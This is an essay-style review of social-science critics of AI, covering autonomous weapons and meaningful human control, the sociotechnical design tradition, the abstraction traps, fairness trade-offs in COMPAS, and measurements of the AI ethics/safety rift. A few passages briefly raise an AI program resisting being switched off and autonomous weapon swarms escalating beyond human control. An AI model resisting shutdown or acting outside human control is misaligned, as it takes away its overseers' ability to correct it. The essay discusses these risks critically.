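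Suchman replied in 2016 that the burden of proof lay with the weapons' supporters. Some delegates had said the technology "may evolve" to meet the law's requirements, and she answered that this was not a statement of fact based on evidence. She was right about that, although her own view that the problem is unsolvable was also a prediction.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) goes further than Arkin and argues that the critics misunderstand the principle of distinction. It also says they define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how militaries are developing and using them. The law forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately. If the principle governs how people attack, a commander might comply with it by choosing carefully where to send a weapon, even one that could not recognise a civilian. For example, a torpedo that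 hunts warships in an empty sea doesn't have to pick fighters out of a crowd. Sauer notes that autonomy was advancing fastest under water and in the air, where there is less clutter.

Suchman had considered a version of this argument, in which a weapon patrols a zone where any human being is a legitimate target. She answered that there was less and less agreement about where the battlefield ends in war. When she restated the argument in 2025, she added that someone inside such a zone might surrender. These are good objections to a machine that patrols a town but weaker ones at sea, so her case supports a ban on weapons that hunt individual people better than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons.

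### From the weapon to the war

Suchman's evidence contained a second argument that does not depend on machines being poor at recognition. The campaigners wanted to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase they chose so that a government could not satisfy it by having somebody press a button. Suchman uses a scale by Sharkey to explain what might count:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
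2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects one target and a person has to approve it.
4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects the target and attacks.

Sharkey thought that only the first level, and possibly the second, gave a person enough control. At the fourth, if a program proposed a target every 20 seconds, its operator would face 180 decisions an hour and could hardly investigate any of them. Suchman's greater concern was that weapons would make meaningful control impossible, because each side automates to keep up with the other, which leaves people less and less time to judge. Better software would make this worse, because the more often a program is right, the harder it is to justify the delay a person causes.

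Suchman and Jutta Weber developed the theory behind this in *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), a chapter in a book on the law of autonomous weapons. They argued that autonomy depends on how people and machines are arranged and doesn't belong to a person or device alone, so anyone who wants to know who is responsible for a killing has to examine the whole sociotechnical system. For example, a drone pilot with an hour and a telephone can do things that the same pilot cannot do in 20 seconds. This view helps someone designing a command post. It also avoids the question of whether a machine can be a moral agent, on which Johnson and Floridi had spent years.

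In *Il/legal War* (2025), a chapter she wrote after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Suchman reprinted much of the Geneva paper and then discussed its limits. She still thinks the machines cannot comply with the law. But she now objects that "meaningful human control" accepts the premise that people can fight wars rationally if the right person is in charge of the weapon. In 2016 she had quoted a warning that machines working from ever larger databases would calculate whom it was legal to kill. In 2025 she writes that Israel's army has made this a reality in Gaza, and she calls its use of algorithmic targeting "criminal".

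Suchman's main example is Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Gun leaked an American request for help in spying on UN delegates whose support the United States wanted. The government charged her, then dropped the case in 2004 after her lawyer threatened to challenge the legality of the war in court. No autonomous weapon was involved, but Suchman uses the case to ask whether meaningful human control might include refusing to deploy a weapon in an illegal war. The humans she has in mind now include everyone in whose name a government fights, as well as operators and commanders.

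When Suchman led CPSR's discussions in the 1980s, its members were torn between calling computerised weapons wrong and calling them unworkable, and she moved between the two positions over the next forty years. In Geneva she argued that the weapons were unworkable, or at least that nobody could make them lawful. By 2025 she thought this was not enough. Her newer argument, that the weapons are wrong, will hold however much image recognition improves. But it is much less useful to a diplomat drafting a protocol on weapons, and Suchman still calls the campaign for human control vital.

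### Collins and the fear of stupid machines

According to the summary of *Artifictional intelligence* (Collins, 2018), the greater present threat is that we will "readily enslave ourselves to stupid computers", which Harry Collins calls the Surrender. *Computer says* (Timms, 2018), a review for British psychologists, repeats his example of an airline's computer that would not accept that Harry Collins and Harold Collins were the same man. A check-in clerk could see that they were, but that doesn't help if the clerk has to follow the computer's decision.

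Collins thinks that people are too impressed by fictional machines. *From the Reel to the Real*, a chapter in the same book as Suchman's, gives some evidence that fiction does affect what people think. It reports a survey of 510 people in India about stories of AI in war. Asked which kind of story had influenced their thinking most, 25 per cent chose machine uprisings and 35 per cent chose dominance. Only 5 per cent said that none had. But people can believe something because of a film and still be right.

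People who study AI risk seldom answered any of the critics directly, but Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute answered Collins. In *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), he welcomed a sociologist's view of a subject that computer scientists and philosophers dominate, but complained that Collins hardly discusses the Surrender. Psychologists had been studying why people defer to computers, under the name of automation bias, and had learned something about how to prevent it. Collins did not mention their work. Baum thought the Surrender should not have been in the book's title, because the book is mostly about how to make computers more capable.

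Collins cited his own career to support his old claim that a machine has to join a society to master its language. After years among gravitational-wave physicists, he could answer questions about their field so well that physicists could not tell him from one of their own. He also used Google Translate to turn a cricketer's remark, "I field at short leg", into other languages and back. The remark kept its meaning through Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers play cricket, but came back from French as "I plant with short leg".

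Baum thought Collins was probably right that deep learning, the method behind current AI, could not master language. But most of the artificial general intelligence researchers he had once surveyed expected that a machine could manage with little more than a text or voice connection to the world, and he suspected they were right too. The language models that soon followed have supported the researchers' view more than Collins's.

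Collins, the sociologist, was telling engineers how to reach human-level AI, and it was Baum, the researcher on catastrophic risk, who objected that Collins treated the field as pure science and ignored its effects on society. Baum wrote that one might have expected a sociologist to care more about ethics, and that Collins's wish to run AI like gravitational physics was bad advice. They agreed that AI's distant future deserved attention in the present. Different subject matter therefore cannot fully explain what kept the two sides apart, since here they shared a subject and still wanted different things from it.

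Collins later came to fear fluent machines as well as stupid ones. Suchman's view of what machines can do has changed less. In a 2021 afterword to her 1986 talk, she wrote that her 1987 argument about plans still held and that there had been "notably little progress" towards machines that could engage in social interaction. ChatGPT appeared the following year. She could reply that producing fluent text is not social interaction in her sense, which requires both parties to keep working out together what is going on. Still, a reader who relied on her 2021 assessment would have been badly prepared for the next two years.

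### Jansen, Smith, Parnas and Chapman

Diana Forsythe died in 1997 and Susan Leigh Star in 2010, before autonomous weapons and AI risk became urgent issues. Some of the other critics returned to AI late in their careers.

Sue Curry Jansen's "What Was Artificial Intelligence?" first appeared in 2002, after two AI booms had failed. The past tense in the title was a reminder of AI's half-century of extravagant forecasts. When Jansen returned to the subject in 2021, she assumed that AI had "finally crossed the long-awaited threshold" and that this had discredited her scepticism. But when she read what its promoters were now writing, she found "similar tropes, the same breathless expectancy". She reported that she "did not blush" on rereading her essay, and she reissued it in 2022 without changing her mind.

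She did grant that programs had made substantial progress, and mentioned the victories at chess and Go. But her test could not have overturned her scepticism, because she compared what people said about AI in 1985 with what they said in 2021. People selling a product may describe it in the same language whether or not it works.

Jansen was also closer to AI risk research than her conclusions suggest. One of the three critics she relied on in 2002 was Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In 2000 he had warned in *Wired* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could threaten humanity more than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. She approved of his warning because he blamed people. The technologies would be powerful, easy to obtain and easy to abuse, and until then military strategists, contractors and entrepreneurs had discussed them without the public. An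 AI risk researcher could cite the same article for its account of the danger.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith returns to the gap between what computers do and what responsibility requires. He separates reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, the deliberate thought of someone who is committed to being right about the world and cares what happens in it. He does not deny that reckoning can be superhuman, but he fears that people will give reckoning machines work that needs judgment and come to expect no more than reckoning from each other. In 1985 he had said that nobody knew what human responsibility was, and the book is partly his attempt to explain it.

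Parnas changed his views the least. In "The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence" (2017), he argues that the risk comes from programs that nobody can trust, as he had written of rule-based programs in 1985. His complaint is about how people write software and does not involve programs with a will of their own.

David Chapman, who built programs with Philip Agre in the 1980s, came closest to the alignment community. His *Better without AI* (2023) takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, but its argument does not depend on a superintelligent agent. Chapman thinks AI is dangerous because of the power people let it have, and that a system can do enormous damage without anything like a mind. His main example is the programs already in use that select what people see online to hold their attention for advertisers. These programs can damage a society's ability to make sense of events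 and govern itself. The example combines two descriptions of AI that most writers had kept separate, since the program is built to maximize a number and a company profits from it.

### Why weapons and not extinction

Of the nine original critics, only Suchman made autonomous weapons a main subject. She could apply an argument she already had, because the principle of distinction is the kind of rule she had been studying since the 1980s. Her earlier dispute with Winograd was about who gets to put people into categories, and the same question applied to classifying people as "civilian" or "combatant", where a mistake could kill someone.

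Suchman also had colleagues and a forum for discussing autonomous weapons. She had learned at CPSR how to argue with generals about software, and diplomats in Geneva invited specialists to help them define an autonomous weapon. The study of extinction risk had no comparable forum in the early 2010s, and researchers in that field were not asking anthropologists for evidence.

Her doubts about AI also gave her a strong reason to oppose autonomous weapons, but little reason to fear that a machine would outwit humanity.

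Suchman has also given a reason unrelated to capability. In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023), she examines how people came to treat AI as a single thing, even while arguing about it. She notes that this settled picture attracts investment, and she suspects that even hostile controversy strengthens it, because people who debate what AI will do to them have already agreed that there is an "it" that does things. On this view, signing a warning about extinction would help the companies she wants to restrain. A weapon does not present the same difficulty, because it has a manufacturer, a budget line and a ministry that ordered it.

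The argument is a fair warning about the word "AI", but it does not apply to every claim about machines with goals. A researcher does not have to assume that all AI is one thing to ask whether a particular program will resist being switched off. Suchman examines a weapon this specifically, and she could have examined such a program the same way.

The weapons debate did include a fear of losing control. Sauer describes a crisis in which two countries field swarms of autonomous weapons that react to each other at machine speed. Nobody could have tested how the swarms would interact, because neither side has access to the other's software, and stock-trading programs had already shown how such interactions can go wrong. He thought an accidental war was entirely possible. His scenario doesn't involve machines with desires of their own, and each one may be working as its designers intended. When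 the chairman in Geneva asked the speakers about predictability, Suchman answered that speed and complexity make a system of people and machines harder to predict, so its designers must build in time for people to stop and think. Her example was launch on warning, the policy of firing nuclear missiles before the enemy's have landed.

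## 1996–2026: How the critiques became part of AI ethics

Most of the critics never studied the programs that AI ethics is now mainly about, such as those that score defendants or sort job applications. Others brought the critics' ideas into AI ethics. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) warned computer scientists that mathematical methods for making such programs fair can fail once a court or an employer uses the programs. They wrote that they were echoing Suchman, Collins, Agre and Forsythe, who had made similar criticisms of an earlier wave of AI.

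### From the coal face to machine learning

In 1949 Britain needed more coal than its newly nationalised mines were producing. Output had not kept pace with the new machinery, absenteeism averaged 20 per cent, and many miners were leaving for factory jobs. The Tavistock Institute, a London research organisation whose founders included psychiatrists, was looking for ways to raise productivity without much new equipment. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that Ken Bamforth, a trainee there, revisited the Yorkshire colliery where he had been a miner and reported an unusual arrangement in a new seam, the Haighmoor.

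Elsewhere in the pit, mechanisation had given each man a single task and left supervisors to coordinate the men. In the Haighmoor, small groups swapped jobs and shifts and mostly supervised themselves. Trist found low absenteeism, few accidents and high output. A manager had devised the technical scheme, but the miners had proposed who would do what, with their union's support. The miners told the researchers they had revived the way small groups worked before mechanisation.

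Trist and Bamforth published the first study in 1951. Trist came to see a workplace as a "socio-technical system", in which output and job satisfaction both depend on how well the people and the equipment fit together. Engineers had usually designed whatever organisation the machines seemed to require, but the work at the Haighmoor seam showed that they could choose a different one. One seam is weak evidence, especially since better roof control had made the new arrangement possible and may account for some of the output. But the Institute continued its research in the mines, and the Wellcome Collection archive record *National Coal Board (NCB)* describes a project that ran with interruptions for eight years in the 1950s, with researchers inside the workplace. Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared mining methods at several levels of mechanisation in the pits of north-west Durham.

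According to Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design*, the socio-technical movement mainly aimed to make jobs more humane and to bring democracy to the workplace. Its practitioners spoke of "the joint optimization of the social and technical systems", meaning that companies should consider workers' needs when they bring in machines. One of their principles was to specify no more than necessary, which often meant giving a group clear objectives and letting it decide how to meet them. The Tavistock researchers wanted each project to improve bad working conditions as well as add to knowledge (Mumford, 2006). Participatory design later had similar aims. By 1973 Swedish industry had between 500 and 1,000 projects to improve work, but few of the efforts companies made in the 1970s lasted. After Italy's economic crisis of 1974, managers there brought back the old production methods to break the unions.

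STS scholars use "sociotechnical" more loosely, for any system that combines technical and social parts. That covers nearly every technology, including the badly run mines that Trist wanted to change. Selbst and colleagues took the word from STS. They explain it through writers such as Bruno Latour and John Law, and cite neither Trist nor Mumford. Computer scientists who learned the word from them would not have known that it was once associated with miners arranging their own shifts.

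### Three kinds of bias

Brey (1998) observed that writers on computer ethics tended to take the design of computer systems for granted and ask how people should use or regulate them. Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had examined the design itself two years earlier, in "Bias in Computer Systems". Friedman and Peter Kahn had already argued that designers should not make programs look like agents.

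Friedman and Nissenbaum call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Both conditions matter. If a clerk's typing error costs one applicant a council flat, that is unfair but not systematic. If a program rounds every applicant's income down to the nearest pound, that is systematic but harms nobody. They then sort bias by where it comes from. A hypothetical program that ranks people waiting for council flats could have all three kinds:

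- **Pre-existing bias** comes from institutions, practices and attitudes outside the program. Housing officers have long kept the better flats from people on one estate, and the programmer turns their habit into a rule that subtracts points for that address.
- **Technical bias** comes from technical constraints. The screen has room for 20 names, and the program lists applicants with equal scores alphabetically. Officers usually choose from the first screen, so Ms Young waits longer than Mr Adams.
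- **Emergent bias** appears when people use the program. It sends reminders only in English, which caused no trouble at first. Ten years later many applicants cannot read English well, miss the reminders and lose their places.

Someone inspecting the code at its release could have found the address rule and the alphabetical list, but the reminders would have looked harmless because the applicants who could not read them had not yet arrived.

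Friedman then developed a method called value-sensitive design with Kahn and Alan Borning, who had written about false missile warnings while active in CPSR. Designers who follow it work out whom a system will affect, including people who never use it, and what those people value. They also study how people behave and check which technical features help or hinder them. For the housing program, they would have talked to applicants' families as well as the officers, and might have found out about the reminders. But the method does not specify who should decide when values conflict, such as when applicants want to know which officer rejected them and the officers want to stay anonymous. Suchman had raised much the same problem about The Coordinator.

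In 2018 Friedman and the linguist Emily Bender proposed data statements, in which the makers of a language dataset describe whose speech or writing it contains. Selbst and colleagues cite data statements as one of several ways to tell people what a program is suitable for.

### Fairness as a number

By then many programs were learning from data instead of following rules written by people. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces worries about bias in such programs to data-mining researchers in the 2000s. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica brought these worries to public attention by investigating COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, which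 created COMPAS, replied that the program was fair because it was equally accurate for both groups.

Both could be right, as some made-up figures show.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Defendants labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk, and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled high risk, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |

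In each group, 60 per cent of the people with the label reoffend, so the label means the same thing for everyone. The program also correctly labels 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group. But it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend (40 per cent), and only 8 of the 80 in group B (10 per cent).

No amount of better programming short of perfection would remove this conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of labelled people who reoffend, and *t* the share of reoffenders whom the program labels. The share of harmless people whom it labels is then

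*f* = *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, *f* has to be higher in the group with the higher *p*, unless the program never raises a false alarm. Someone therefore has to decide which inequality to accept. Selbst and colleagues argue that this decision depends on the setting. An employer who interviews an unsuitable applicant wastes an hour, but a court that makes the equivalent mistake may keep a harmless person in jail.

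The critics of the 1980s and 1990s had nothing like these measures, which are a real gain. A journalist with court records can use them to show that a program treats two groups differently, without spending a year in a courthouse. But the measures cannot show whether the records are right. If police arrest people in group A for things they overlook in group B, *p* partly measures policing.

### The five abstraction traps

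Selbst and colleagues, who included computer scientists, a legal scholar and a sociologist, begin with abstraction. Computing students learn in their first lessons to describe a program by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of a whole court or employment system, so nobody can guarantee it by examining only the program that system uses. They name five mistakes that result from doing so, which they call traps.

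Researchers fall into the Framing Trap when they leave out part of the system that produces the outcome. Suppose a program recommends jailing 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups before trial. The judge follows every recommendation for one group but releases ten of the 30 in the other. The court then jails 30 people from one group and 20 from the other, even though the program met its guarantee of equal treatment. Selbst and colleagues suggest borrowing John Law's idea of "heterogeneous engineering", which means planning for people and machines together. A mobile phone, for instance, is useless without chargers, technical standards and a company to carry the calls. Selbst and colleagues want designers to include at least one social element in what they model, such as how judges respond to scores.

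The Portability Trap comes from programmers' pride in writing code that works anywhere. The same method can predict who will default on a loan, do badly at a job or commit a crime, so a researcher may attach a definition of fairness to it and offer both for use everywhere. But courts and employers need different things from fairness, and even two courts may need different things. Selbst and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity. Akrich called the use that designers expect a "script", and Selbst and colleagues ask programmers to write down the use they expect.

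In the Formalism Trap, a formula takes the place of a social concept. American law forbids an employer to fire a woman because of her race, but may allow him to fire her for another reason. The outcome is identical, so a measure based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two. Researchers had also turned into a definition of discrimination an official guideline under which a hiring test is suspect if one group's pass rate is below 80 per cent of another's. In law, a pass rate below that threshold only starts the argument. The employer can answer that the test is relevant to the job, and the applicant can reply that the employer refused to use an equally good test that discriminates less.

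Selbst and colleagues explain this trap using Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's work on how a technology settles into its final form. Different groups want the technology to solve different problems, and the argument ends when the relevant groups consider their problems solved. Sometimes people just declare a problem solved, or redefine it to suit the solution they have. Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers in their own field could do this to fairness, as "accidental kingmakers" who favour whichever groups they already know.

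The Ripple Effect Trap concerns what happens after people start using a program. When two similar hospitals acquired CT scanners, radiologists and technicians made the machines part of an existing struggle over who was in charge. Rob Kling, who had taught computing students about office politics, called this "reinforcement politics", because established groups use new technology to strengthen their position. People also adapt to being measured. COMPAS relied partly on defendants' answers to a questionnaire, including how many of their friends had been arrested. A defendant who guesses the question's purpose may lie, and a program built on honest answers will then score him wrongly.

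The Solutionism Trap is the failure to consider that the best answer may not involve technology. A court that wants to jail fewer people before trial, for example, could release everyone charged with a non-violent crime by default, without scoring them. Selbst and colleagues rely here less on STS than on human-computer interaction, where researchers had already argued that the right decision is sometimes to design nothing. They recommend working through the traps in reverse order, so that the question of whether to use technology comes first.

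Their argument is strongest on framing, because the judge can undo the guarantee even if the program works exactly as its makers promised. It is weaker on where to draw the line, because a designer cannot tell from "at least one social element" whether to model the judge, the police or the bus that gets defendants to court. Most of their discussion concerns one kind of program, used in criminal courts. They do not count how many projects fall into each trap, or test whether projects that avoid the traps are fairer.

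### Agre's readers, FAccT and AI Now

Selbst and colleagues presented the traps in January 2019 at the conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now known as FAccT. The conference grew out of a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and Green (2021), in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, dates its first annual meeting to February 2018. Andrus and colleagues describe its members as actively engaging with criticism from STS. Computer scientists who wanted to use Suchman or Forsythe now had a meeting in their own discipline where people would answer them. The critics' books had already been in libraries for decades, so this supports the institutional explanation.

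The AI Now Institute opened at New York University in 2017 to study AI's social effects. Kate Crawford, one of its founders, wrote *Atlas of AI* (2021), which traces AI back to lithium mines, warehouses and the people who label data. The book extends Forsythe's interest in unrecorded work from a laboratory to a global industry.

Philip Agre's 1997 essay "Toward a Critical Technical Practice: Lessons Learned in Trying to Reform AI" reached some of the same readers. Selbst and colleagues cite it. "Critical Technical Awakenings", by Maya Malik and Momin Malik, echoes Agre's phrase in its title. The article appeared in December 2021 in the special issue that Green edited, and is about how people from technical disciplines come to take a more critical view of their work. Agre's own view had changed in this way, which may be why he appeals to computer scientists whose views are starting to change.

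Companies adopted the language of ethics too. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which two dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. He thinks such efforts are vague and toothless, and that they focus on individual engineers rather than the business. He also fears "ethics-washing", in which a company talks about ethics to deflect criticism and regulation. He lists OpenAI among the industry's ethical efforts. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others set it up in 2015 out of concern about an "existential threat" from AI. Green proposes asking who defines "ethics" and what it does in practice, as the critics had asked about "intelligence".

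### From miners to defendants

Power, labour and context are now ordinary subjects in AI ethics, but the critics' long fieldwork mostly did not carry over. Forsythe had spent years with the engineers she wrote about. Selbst and colleagues urge computer scientists to work with people who know the setting, but accept that some will not have the chance, and ask these researchers to model what people do or at least state the limits of their results. Sociologists still do long fieldwork, and Selbst and colleagues use it. Their claim that judges do not consistently follow risk scores, for instance, relies partly on Angèle Christin's comparison of newsrooms and criminal courts. But researchers in fair machine learning can cite such a study without doing fieldwork themselves.

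Workers' control over design has also largely disappeared. The Haighmoor miners decided who did which job, and the typographers in the UTOPIA project tried out cardboard mock-ups of equipment with their union's support. Selbst and colleagues suggest consulting advocacy groups and giving a defence lawyer a formal chance to contest a score. A defendant could then object to a result, but would have no say in whether the court buys the program. This is partly because the people at risk have changed. Defendants and job applicants do not work with the software, cannot strike and may encounter it only once. But the clerks and probation officers who use it every day are in much the same position as the miners, and could likewise help plan how it fits into their work.

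### A label without a method

Andrus and colleagues complain that AI researchers use "sociotechnical" inconsistently. They compare fair machine learning, AI safety and research on robots and other automated systems that work alongside people. Each field defines the gap between a technical system and society differently, and presents it as one its own tools can close. As a result, they write, it is unclear whether the research advances the public interest, undermines it or neglects it. They add that researchers can skilfully avoid the abstraction traps and still put off dealing with the risks.

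Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, show how far the meaning of "sociotechnical" can shift. They trace the word to the coal-mine study, explain joint optimisation and cite the traps. They then represent society as a game in which people and AI systems are players with numerical rewards, and look for rules under which the AI systems, pursuing their own rewards, produce the result that people want. In their simplest example, two AI agents each want as much cake as possible and a person wants an equal division. If the agent that cuts the cake has to choose last, it will cut evenly.

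Zhang and colleagues' method could help where designers know each agent's goals. But it comes from economics, and its definition of fairness in the cake example is the kind of substitution that the Formalism Trap describes. It defines fairness by the largest difference between any two shares, regardless of whether one of the eaters baked the cake.

Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, offer a reply to the complaint, although all four of them had helped to make it. They propose examining any area of AI along four axes, which they try out on consumer drones. For a program that scores defendants before trial, the questions might be:

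- **Value:** What counts as success? It could be fewer missed hearings, or fewer people in jail.
- **Optimization:** How well does the problem in the computer match the real one? If defendants miss hearings because they cannot afford the fare, a risk score leaves out the cause.
- **Consensus:** Who agreed to the measure of success, and who was absent?
- **Failure:** What will the court do if the measure turns out to be wrong?

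These questions give the word some content, because a project whose members cannot answer them has little claim to the word. But they come with no method for finding the answers, and Dean and colleagues deliberately avoid prescribing any one sociotechnical theory. An engineer could deal with the question of consensus in an afternoon by listing the interested parties at her desk.

Trist's researchers went to the workplace, tried changes together with the people there, and compared the results over time. A court could do something similar with a scoring program. Selbst and colleagues suggest pilot studies, which could show whether judges follow the program's recommendations before every court in the state buys the software.

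## 2020–2026: How far apart AI ethics and AI safety are, by measurement

By 2020 two fields were studying how AI might do harm, and their researchers often presented at the same computing conferences. One, AI ethics, had adopted many of the science-studies critics' arguments. The other, AI safety, includes most alignment research as well as work on making AI systems reliable and hard to attack. People in both fields describe a rift between them, and some researchers have recently tried to measure it.

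### The pause letter

The rift became very public in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and collected 31,810 signatures. The letter described a race to build "powerful digital minds" that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. To support the claim that AI poses profound risks, it cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and, in the same footnote, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of ever larger language models.

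The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers replied on 31 March in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They accused the letter's writers of "fearmongering and AI hype" and wrote that the focus on imaginary minds drew attention away from exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that people in the far future deserve great weight in present decisions. They also argued that describing software as a mind misplaces the blame for what it does: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Johnson and Verdicchio had argued much the same in 2017. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters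 also reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

The institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff called discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers "also deeply concerning", and said they had supported the European Union's AI Act and arms control for autonomous weapons. They considered present and future harms "not mutually exclusive challenges". They conceded that they might be wrong to think that AI could match the best humans and would do so sooner than many expected.

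Both sides wanted laws to help people tell synthetic media from real media and to make companies answer for the harm their products cause. Both said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, though Gebru and her colleagues added that academics should not make them either, and that migrants, gig workers and artists should have a say. Their complaint that the letter addressed no ongoing harm was partly unfair, because the letter mentioned propaganda and asked for watermarks. But it did not mention the people who filter toxic text for a living, or the artists whose work companies had used without permission.

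### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

On 30 May 2023 more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who were running OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies building the technology. The next month a *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

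*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets this charge out as an argument. The first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to do the same with legislation. The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from real harms.

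Swoboda and colleagues, who include Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, find the first premise poorly supported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They also say that more money could pay for work on present harms too. Their point about causes is sound, but their argument that money could help with both problems does not show that it did.

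The best direct test of whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi report in a University of Zurich news item that awareness of immediate harms persisted even after apocalyptic warnings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the AI-risk forum LessWrong, cites the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

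That goes too far, because critics such as Gebru were worried mostly about regulators, funders and journalists, and an experiment on newspaper readers does not show how ministers spend their time. The evidence about officials is mixed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, only one of the four roundtables on risk dealt with fairness, rights and democracy. Among funders, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, more per year than its earlier grant. None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings.

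The charge also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, an essay first published in 2023, call the likelihood of uncontrollable AI arguably a root of the dispute. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will regard time spent on it as wasted, while someone who thinks it is one in ten may regard work on biased software as trivial by comparison. Evidence about attention cannot settle how likely the catastrophe is. Bristow and colleagues also point out that warnings of extinction make AI companies' products sound powerful, which helps the companies recruit staff and attract investors. They could benefit this way even if the warnings were true.

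### Who writes papers with whom

Public quarrels are a poor guide to how researchers work, because the people who sign open letters may not be typical. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The conferences included large general meetings on machine learning or language processing, and three that specialised in ethics or safety, including FAccT. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442.

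They labelled a paper "pure safety" if it contained only safety terms, "pure ethics" if it contained only ethics terms, and "mixed" if it contained both. They labelled each author similarly, by combining the scores of that author's papers. Then they drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together.

Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two members of the same group. They report 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for links involving an ethics researcher. They take the overall figure to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

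This is hard to reconcile with their own count of authors. Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, they label 27 per cent pure safety, 22 per cent pure ethics and 51 per cent mixed. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because its terms would count towards both and make at least one of them mixed. Any link between the two groups must therefore involve a mixed author.

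For every 100 links between the groups, the published 73.5 per cent implies about 277 links within safety, and the published 68.2 per cent implies about 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 links within a group, or 83.1 per cent. The figures fit so exactly that the calculation probably used only two groups and put each mixed author in one of them. If so, the result means that people who lean towards safety mostly write with each other, as do people who lean towards ethics. The pattern is real, since choosing co-authors at random would keep only about half the links within a group, but this is a much weaker claim than the one about people who work exclusively on one subject.

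Some homophily is also inevitable when people write in teams, because a paper with ten authors creates 45 links at once, all between people who share at least that subject. To find out whether 83.1 per cent is unusual, someone would have to measure another pair of neighbouring fields in the same way, such as computer vision and robotics.

Roytburg and Miller's other well-known figure has a similar problem. Their abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields to 5 per cent of papers, and they kept this claim when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. But the results are about authors, not papers. The 5 per cent of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A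 few very well-connected people hold this network together whatever they study, so the figure is weak evidence about the rift.

They also counted the pairs of authors connected by a chain of five or fewer links. Such chains connected 23.6 per cent of pairs within safety, 16.9 per cent of pairs from different fields, and 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics. On average, an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected in this way to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, so ethics may be too scattered to form a camp.

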